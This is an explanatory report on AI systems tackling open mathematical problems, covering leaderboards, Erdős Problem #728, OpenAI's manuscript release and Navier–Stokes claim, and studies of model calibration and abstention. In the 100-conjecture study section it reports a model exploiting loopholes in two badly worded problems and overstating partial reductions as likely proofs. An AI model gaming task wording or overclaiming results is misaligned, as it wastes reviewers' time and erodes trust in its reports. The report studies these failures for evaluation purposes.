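### Answers that nobody has checked

In June 2026, Stanford University's *About Unsolved Questions* listed nine models and still only 10 solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest validator pass rate, with 88 of 500 answers passing (17.6%), but it had no confirmed solutions, so it ranked sixth, below models with far fewer passes.

Some of GPT-5's 88 answers may still be right. If they were right about as often as the answers people checked in 2025, about nine would be correct. The leaderboard does not show how many of the 88 anyone has reviewed. Reviewing had probably slowed down or stopped, because the total had not changed since September 2025 and the only news item on the page was from August 2025. GPT-5's leaderboard score of 0 out of 500 is easy to misread as 500 failures. Older models may rank higher partly because they came out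 when people were still reviewing.

Nie and colleagues hope that badges and public credit will attract reviewers, and that teachers and students will find it useful to look for errors in the answers. These rewards are small compared with the hours or days it can take to check a proof, which may turn out to cite a paper that doesn't exist. Many askers may also have lost interest in their questions. The most popular question in the set, with 873 votes, dates from 2013.

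Nie and colleagues expect early reviewers to be mostly AI researchers and hobbyists. They can look up references and spot answers that avoid the question, but few can confirm a proof in a specialised field. This probably adds to the bias towards wrong answers. An open website also needs moderators, since people may try to manipulate a model's results.

### Erdős Problem #728

Readers of the Erdős forum already care about the problems, so a claimed solution can get a much faster response there. This happened with Problem #728, which an AI system solved in January 2026.

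The problem is to find how large k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if a = 6, b = 5 and n = 10, then k = 1, and 10! × 1! is 42 times 6! × 5!. Without some limit on a and b, the problem is trivial, because if b = n, then k = a, so the two products are equal and k can be as large as we like.

The wording on the website did not make clear what Erdős had intended. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one version. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. Forum users then agreed on what the problem should mean and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would also work for the agreed version. The model's answer was yes, and Aristotle produced a new Lean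 proof on 6 January.

The new proof shows that k can be about as large as any fixed multiple of log n, even if a and b must both stay below n by some fixed proportion. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which reduces the problem to finding an m for which (2m)!/(m! × m!) is a multiple of (m + k)!/(m! × k!).

To do this, the proof compares how often each prime p divides the two numbers. By a theorem of Kummer, the number of times p divides (2m)!/(m! × m!) equals the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and adding it to itself takes three carries, so 14!/(7! × 7!) = 3,432 is divisible by 2³ but not by 2⁴. The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries for every prime up to 2k, and for which none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Counting the values of m that fail shows that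 at least one value between M and 2M works whenever M is large enough.

Lean had confirmed the proof, but forum users still wanted to know whether a person had supplied part of the idea and whether anyone had solved the problem before. Some thought the second proof relied on a human observation. Barreto explained that it didn't, and Terence Tao supported him. KoishiChan, a user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI systems had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one.

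The result was still close to existing work. Nat Sothanaphan wrote *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, a readable version of the Lean proof, with a lot of help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. He reports that forum users also contacted Carl Pomerance, who had published related results in 2015. On 11 January, Pomerance replied that a similar result should follow from a modification of his earlier argument, and he then wrote up a slightly stronger version. The AI solution seems to have been the first, but an expert who looked at the problem could apparently have solved it quickly with known methods.

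All this took about a week. The people involved had different skills, and none of them had to do the whole review. Lean also checked every step of the proof, which would have been the most time-consuming part, but most of UQ's reviewers don't have such help.

### Why a list of AI solutions is not a success rate

Volunteers also keep a wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. The discussion of problem #728 shows that an entry can require a lot of judgement about whether the solution is full or partial, how much humans helped the AI, and whether the solution is new.

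These judgements can go badly wrong when nobody consults the community first. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. GPT-5 had only found the existing papers mentioned earlier. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom objected right away, and OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

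Even an accurate count of AI solutions doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts, and so do company announcements. The count could rise because models have improved, because more people are trying, or because they have turned to easier problems.

The solutions aren't independent. AI systems solved #729 on 10 January and #401 on 11 January, and forum users then noticed that variations on the argument for #728 were enough for both. A count of solved problems would include all three, although their solutions rely largely on one idea.

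### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The Erdős wiki lacks a comparable figure for the number of problems attempted. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because some of the results are only partial solutions, others may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it considered minor.

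OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts mentioned earlier after only one day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it did so because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Public review worked quickly if outsiders found the error, but if OpenAI found it, the company could have avoided the withdrawals by doing the audit before publication.

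Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about the results without a complete Lean proof.

Experts read only a small part of the release in the first days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, about 4% of the total. He thought only seven were relevant and found just one with a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, since OpenAI's guide to the manuscripts is about 40 pages long.

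Poor writing slows this work further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and its answer described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". These reactions don't show that a proof is wrong, because a reader can give up on a paper without finding an error in it, and ChatGPT is an unreliable validator.

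Some of the questions may not have a human asker waiting for an answer. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with certain questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, and it has not published the prompts, which UQ's website requires. If the suspicion is right, nobody can say what those questions were supposed to mean, and fewer people have a reason to read the answers.

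OpenAI also depends on the goodwill of people outside the company. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which would have given reviewers fewer papers to start with and let them concentrate on what the results meant. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results but had not set any dates when it announced this.

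At the end of November, Infobae gave the same figures for withdrawals and Lean proofs as in October. There seems to be no public count of how many results without Lean proofs have been confirmed by independent experts, so most of them are best described as unverified.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

A single famous result gets far more attention. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that its speed grows without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving this problem. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says it has proved statements C and D in the institute's description of the problem, the versions in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

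About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes proof for 88 hours, and formalizing it in Lean took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the problem solved in its headline on the day of the announcement. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted, however, that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

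The evidence for this result is better than for most of the October manuscripts because Lean has checked a proof of it. However, Anders Hansen's team found that the written paper does not match the Lean proof, so Lean's check does not cover the paper.

Much of the public criticism was about OpenAI's conduct. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians who thought the company had rushed out the result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on a related problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Checking the proof cannot settle this dispute, because a proof can be valid no matter whose ideas it uses.

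The controversy led mathematicians to set up the Princeton panel, which published its first recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI consulted the panel before releasing the October manuscripts, but the panel has not endorsed the results.

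## Model confidence compared with the verdicts

Volunteers and referees would have less to read if a model's confidence showed which of its answers were probably right. A model can estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts, and the probability that its answer is right once it has written one.

The probability of solving a problem can differ greatly from the probability that a finished solution is correct. A mathematician might give herself a 1% chance of settling a famous conjecture, yet be 95% sure of her proof if she finishes one and checks it. Her forecast depends on how long she plans to work, while her confidence in the proof concerns only what she has written. A forecast of success can also turn out wrong without any mathematical mistake, because she may report that she found no proof.

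### How to score stated probabilities

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the problems it gives itself a 70% chance of solving. Suppose a model forecasts its chance of solving each of N problems. Let pᵢ be its forecast for problem i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

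Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0. Forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25, whatever happens.

For the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the forecasts into bands, such as 50–59% and 60–69%. In each band b, which contains N_b problems, we compare the mean forecast p̄_b with the share solved ȳ_b. We then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more problems:

ECE = Σ (N_b/N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

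AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only how well the forecasts rank the problems. We pair every solved problem with every unsolved one and count how often the solved problem had the higher forecast:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

Suppose a model forecasts 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 for four problems and solves only the first. Its Brier score is (0.04 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36)/4 = 0.35. The gap between the forecast and the fraction solved is 0.3 for the two problems at 0.8 and 0.6 for the two at 0.6, so the ECE is 0.45. The solved problem has the same forecast as one unsolved problem and a higher forecast than the other two, which gives an AUROC of 2.5/3, or 0.83. The model is badly overconfident but ranks the problems quite well.

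If the model had forecast 0.25 for all four problems, its Brier score would have been 0.19 and its ECE 0. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, and the forecasts would not have helped anyone choose a problem to work on. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't.

### Forecasts for 100 conjectures

The study of geometric analysis by Khaitan and colleagues mainly tested forecasts. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and gave each a probability between 50% and 99%. Fifty were little known and fifty fairly well known, but none was famous.

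The same model family then worked on the conjectures until 1 September. It could search the web, run calculations and use parallel copies of itself as researchers and reviewers. A claimed solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 of the 100 problems from the main analysis. Five had faulty wording, including the two whose loopholes the model exploited. The other eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model knew about three of these and had given each of them 99%. One was a conjecture that a certain weighted surface area is less than 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. While drawing up the list, the model had found that cubes break this limit. For a cube with sides of length 2a in d dimensions, the weighted area is

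2d · e^(−a²/4) · erf(a/2)^(d−1),

where erf is a standard function from statistics. With d = 9 and a = 2.4, this comes to about 2.01. The model had wrongly listed the other five as open.

That left 87 problems, of which the model solved nine.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
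| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

If the forecasts had been right on average, the model would have solved about 54 problems. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting the actual success rate of 10.3% for every problem would have scored about 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Forecasting 0% every time would have scored 0.103.

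Bad luck can't explain a gap this large. Khaitan and colleagues calculate that if the forecasts were correct and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be about 1 in 10^24. That figure is too extreme because the outcomes weren't independent, but the conclusion hardly depends on it.

The study's design accounts for part of the calibration error. Because the model could not state a probability below 50% and solved only 10% of the problems, its ECE could not have been lower than about 0.40. The model also chose the problems. If it considers many conjectures and keeps those with the highest estimated chances, it will tend to keep the ones it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average across all conjectures. Its forecasts might therefore be more accurate on problems that someone else chose. No human experts made forecasts for the same problems,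 so we don't know how much better a specialist would have done.

Khaitan and colleagues say that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. The model gave a 90% forecast for only one problem, which was about the index of a certain minimal surface, meaning the number of independent ways to deform the surface so that its area shrinks. The model reduced the question to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It gave an 85% chance to a similar conjecture, that another surface has index 4. It showed that the answer depends on the signs of two explicit quantities, but it could not establish those signs. A mathematician would call both results progress, but the hard part of each problem may remain.

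Some of the unsolved problems were certainly within reach, since other people solved three of them after the model had made its forecasts.

### Whether the forecasts rank the problems well

The AUROC was 0.714, so a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were poor as probabilities but can help people decide which problems to give the model. The evidence for this is thin because there were only nine successes.

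In the main example, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (24%) but only 5 of the other 70 (7%). If the forecasts had nothing to do with success, the probability that four or more of the nine successes would fall among those 17 would be about 0.07 by a one-sided Fisher exact test, a little above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The result also depends on the cut-off. At 70%, the split is 6 of 26 against 3 of 61, and the probability falls to about 0.02. At 80%, the split is 3 of 9 against 6 of 78, and the probability is about 0.05. The difference is in the same direction each time, but someone who chose the cut-off after seeing the outcomes could report either a significant or a non-significant result.

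All three calculations treat the problems as independent, but many were related. One compactness argument solved two related problems about magnetic fields, and another method solved three related problems about singularities of surfaces. The nine successes therefore rest on about six main arguments. In an appendix, Khaitan and colleagues allow for this by grouping related problems and resampling whole groups. The resulting 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

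Simply ranking every little-known conjecture above every better-known one works about as well as the model's forecasts. Before the five badly worded problems were removed, the list had 46 little-known open conjectures and 46 better-known ones. The model solved eight of the first group and one of the second. If conjectures in the same group are treated as tied, this ranking has an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.718 for the model's forecasts on the same 92 problems.

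The forecasts still seem to contain some information beyond how well known a problem is, because they had an AUROC of 0.730 among the little-known conjectures alone. Among the better-known conjectures there is almost nothing to measure, because the only success had a forecast of 50%, the lowest allowed.

Subtracting 0.513 from every forecast to correct for overconfidence would lower the mean to the actual success rate of 10.3% and the Brier score to about 0.087. Giving every problem the same 10.3% chance scores 0.093. Even after this hindsight correction, the model's individual forecasts are only slightly better than using the same forecast for every problem.

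Uneven effort may have improved the ranking too. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many attempts, tokens or copies of the model went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it rated as promising, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling. The researchers suggest in the main text that working only on the problems with the highest forecasts would have used computing power more efficiently, but they caution in the appendix that the comparison does not establish any savings.

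Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested different ways of organising a model's work on TCSAlgBench, their set of 398 theorems from recent computer science papers. One system split each theorem once into smaller claims and tried to prove them. Another kept splitting, and chose where to work next using the model's estimates of which claims it could prove. After five runs, the first system had accepted proofs of 93 theorems and the second had 96. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same proofs, the count was 96 for the first system and 84 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may not be well enough calibrated to recognise promising claims, though other differences between the systems could also explain the result.

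### What the model claimed after trying

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted success far more often than it claimed it. At the end of the study, it reported only partial progress on 75 of the 100 conjectures. These count as failed forecasts but not as wrong answers, because the model didn't claim to have solved those conjectures. Of the 11 answers it gave after making its forecasts, nine solved the intended problem.

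The forecasts overestimated the number of solutions sixfold, but most of the finished answers were good. Their quality may be due more to the checks than to the model, since a separate copy of the model reviewed each claim before it counted. Khaitan and colleagues don't say how many claims the reviewers rejected. They also didn't ask the model for the probability that each finished answer was right, so the study can't show whether the model was more confident in the nine good answers than in the two that missed the point.

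### Confidence in finished proofs

TCSAlgBench does record this second kind of confidence. In a separate run on all 398 theorems, each model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 while writing its proof, before the judges saw it. Yang and colleagues then compared these numbers with the verdicts of their GPT-5.5 judges. They used a version of the calibration error that squares the gap in each band, so that large gaps count for more:

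RMS calibration error = √( Σ (N_b/N) (ȳ_b − p̄_b)² )

Here ȳ_b is the share of proofs in band b that the judges accepted. The settings "high", "xhigh" and "max" control how much reasoning a model does.

| Model and setting | Proofs accepted | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7 points |
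| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 1.8% | 2.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the smallest errors, but this doesn't mean it is the best judge of its own proofs. The judges accepted only seven to nine of its 398 proofs at each setting, so a model that gave every proof a 0% chance would also have an error of just a few points, yet it would be no help in finding the good ones. Yang and colleagues likewise say that Opus's figures fit a model whose confidence is low throughout and don't show that it can identify its rare accepted proofs.

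Low confidence for every proof would still be useful. A reader who saw 2% next to each one would know not to spend a week checking any of them, whereas the forecasts in the 100-conjecture study would have encouraged the reader to start.

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to explain by low confidence. If it had given every proof a 0% chance, its error would have been at least 12 to 18 points, depending on the setting, and its actual errors were lower at all three settings. But it could have achieved this by giving every proof a chance of about 15%. An AUROC or a table by confidence band would show whether it was more confident in the proofs that the judges accepted, but Yang and colleagues published neither. GPT-5.5 would probably have had a smaller error if it had given every proof a 0% chance, which suggests that it was overconfident.

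Models may judge finished proofs much better than they forecast success, but comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's errors of 4 to 12 points with the 51 points in the 100-conjecture study can't show this, because the two tests differ in too many ways. The models in TCSAlgBench could state any probability, they did not choose the theorems, and every theorem already had a published proof.

The verdicts in TCSAlgBench also come from a model rather than experts, and no expert checked the proofs it rejected. Yang and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCS-Bench, whose model judge agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs when it had a correct proof to compare them with. If the GPT-5.5 judges misjudged 5% of the 398 proofs, about 20 verdicts would be wrong, more than twice the number of Opus proofs they accepted at any setting.

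A judge from the same model family can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol makes a mistake that GPT-5.5 tends to overlook. GPT-5.6 Sol will be confident in the faulty proof and GPT-5.5 will accept it, so the proof will count as correct in the calibration error. Yang and colleagues also had Opus judge the proofs from their main comparison, and the number of theorems with an accepted proof changed by at most six for any GPT or Opus model. But two judges can accept the same number of proofs but different ones, and the calibration figures use only the GPT-5.5 verdicts.

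Formal exercises avoid this problem because a program can check whether each answer is right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on short proofs in simple formal languages. On a task where models fill in missing steps in chains of equations, Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared the models' stated confidence with their correctness. Many models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that accepting every answer above some confidence threshold would be unreliable.

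Models also often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that the same model would reject when shown that step alone. This suggests that a model may do better by checking its proof one step at a time than by giving a single confidence score for the whole. However, the exercises are artificial and need no mathematics beyond basic logic, so the results may not carry over to research problems.

### Systems that decline to answer

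A system can also signal low confidence by not answering. Researchers describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those answers. A system that answers only when its confidence is very high will have low coverage but should make few mistakes.

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, is the best example from research mathematics. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe how two versions, A and B, attempted the ten questions in First Proof's first batch using different Gemini models. Neither version submitted anything for four of the questions. Feng and colleagues call this self-filtering a key design principle. They think many researchers would accept fewer answers if those answers were more reliable, because experts have little time to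 check them.

After Aletheia produced a proof, another Gemini model reviewed it under a fixed prompt and labelled it correct, fixable or wrong. It then rewrote the proofs it had labelled fixable. No person changed anything in these steps. Feng and colleagues then consulted mathematicians about the 12 remaining proofs and counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions.

| Question | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
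|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved all six questions it attempted, counting a question as solved if at least one of two versions got it right. People decided which version's answer was better. Of all 12 proofs, nine (75%) were right, four of six from version A and five of six from version B. With so few proofs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

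Declining still seems to have helped a good deal. If Aletheia had also submitted a wrong proof for each of the eight gaps in the table, only 9 of 20 would have been right. The publicly available models that answered every question got only two of the ten right, though they may have had less reason to hold back. In the organisers' trials, Abouzaid and colleagues told ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think that "The question has an answer" and asked for a best effort.

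When a system declines to answer questions, it may miss some that it could have answered correctly. If Daniel Litt is right that AI systems together solved about eight of the ten questions, other systems solved about two of the four that Aletheia left blank. Some of the blanks may not reflect doubt, because Feng and colleagues count a question as unanswered whether Aletheia reported finding no solution or ran out of time. They don't give separate figures for the two.

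### Errors that got through Aletheia's checks

The reviewing model was a weak filter. It rejected only one of the 13 proofs it reviewed, version B's attempt at Question 3, and nobody has reported whether that proof was wrong. The experts accepted eight of the ten proofs it labelled correct. The other two were version A's inadequate answer to Question 8 and version B's answer to Question 5, which used an outdated meaning of a technical term. The model labelled the remaining two proofs fixable and rewrote them. One was right, and the other was version A's critically flawed answer to Question 7.

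Version A relied on a rule without showing that its conditions were met. It claimed that if a geometric space has a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs without fixing any, then a number called the Euler characteristic must be even. This is similar to the rule that a finite set has an even number of members if they can all be paired off. But the rule for spaces requires certain finiteness conditions, which the proof did not establish. The organisers' published comments on the question describe the same fallacy.

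Question 7 had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, before the question's author and two colleagues solved it. Aletheia used about ten times as much computing on it as on anything it had attempted before, partly because its proofs took more rounds to pass its internal checker. A pass after many revisions is weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because revising sometimes makes an error harder for the checker to detect instead of fixing it.

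Other researchers have since used the two answers to Question 7 to test their own checking system. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 has difficulty giving a precise refutation of the flawed step because counterexamples are hard to find online and don't seem to be part of the model's knowledge. The answer also relies on an assumption that is conventional for this question but false in general, so a checker may object to the assumption instead of the flawed step. The researchers removed half of the flawed answer and wrote the assumption into it before the test. A model that needs this much help to find an error in a proof is unlikely to lower its confidence in the proof without that help.

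Expert verdicts can change as well. On the evening of 13 February, before the official solutions came out, Feng and colleagues emailed the organisers their own assessment of nine of the 12 proofs. They later reversed three of the nine. They had thought version B's answer to Question 7 was probably wrong, and a misunderstanding with one expert had led them to mark a correct answer to Question 10 as incorrect. Three experts had approved version A's answer to Question 8 after a quick look, but a closer reading revealed gaps.

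Seven experts never fully agreed on version B's answer to Question 8. None found an error, but two thought a key step needed more detail. If a model had assigned 70% confidence to this proof, it would be hard to decide whether to count the outcome as a 1 or a 0.

All these verdicts come from experts Google's own team consulted, and some of those experts had ties to the company. First Proof did not grade the first batch, so the verdicts cannot be compared with an official result. Feng and colleagues published the prompts and proofs, and other mathematicians discussed them on the project's public forum.

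### Declining when right answers are rare

Every question in First Proof had a proof of a few pages. An agent is much less likely to solve an open problem. Liu reports that Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. If an agent solves four of 700 problems and declines to answer 99% of the rest, it will still submit about seven wrong answers, so only 4 of its 11 answers will be right. To be right as often as Aletheia was on First Proof, it could submit only one or two wrong answers for the other 696 problems.

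Research on ordinary questions gives mixed evidence about whether models can be this selective. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examines scientific claims and questions with known answers, and finds that withholding low-confidence answers greatly reduces errors when the system still answers a moderate share of the questions. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong models were bad at declining unanswerable questions and their stated confidence was unreliable. Large models also tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining when they had too little information. An open problem is closer to these cases than to a question with a known answer, since nobody knows whether the available methods are enough to solve it.

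Scoring also affects when a system should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses none, the system should always answer. If a wrong answer loses c points, the system should answer only if it thinks its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty.

Most benchmarks of unsolved questions count only successes, so their scores give a system no reason to hold back a doubtful answer, even though someone has to spend time rejecting it. First Proof's third batch did penalise wrong answers, and Siege left half of the problems in that batch unanswered.

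### The comparison that nobody has published

No published study seems to have compared models' stated probabilities that their finished answers to open problems are right with later expert verdicts. Khaitan and colleagues used open problems but collected only forecasts. Yang and colleagues collected confidence in finished proofs, but the theorems had known proofs and a model judged the answers. Feng and colleagues had expert verdicts, but Aletheia either answered or didn't, without stating a probability.

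First Proof could fill part of this gap with almost no extra work. Its referees already grade every solution, so the organisers would only need to ask each system for the probability that its proof is correct. The problems are not strictly open, because their authors have solved them, but a model that was overconfident about proofs of a few pages would probably be overconfident about harder ones.

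For open problems, it is hard to decide which answers experts should read. If they read only those with high stated confidence, they can measure how often those answers are wrong, but they will miss any right answers with low stated confidence. UQ's reviews have the same limitation, because people mostly checked answers that the validator had accepted. A fairer design would have experts read all the high-confidence answers and a random sample of the others, then weight the results to represent the full set. If 1 in 50 of the low-confidence answers were right, a sample of 100 would contain about two right answers.
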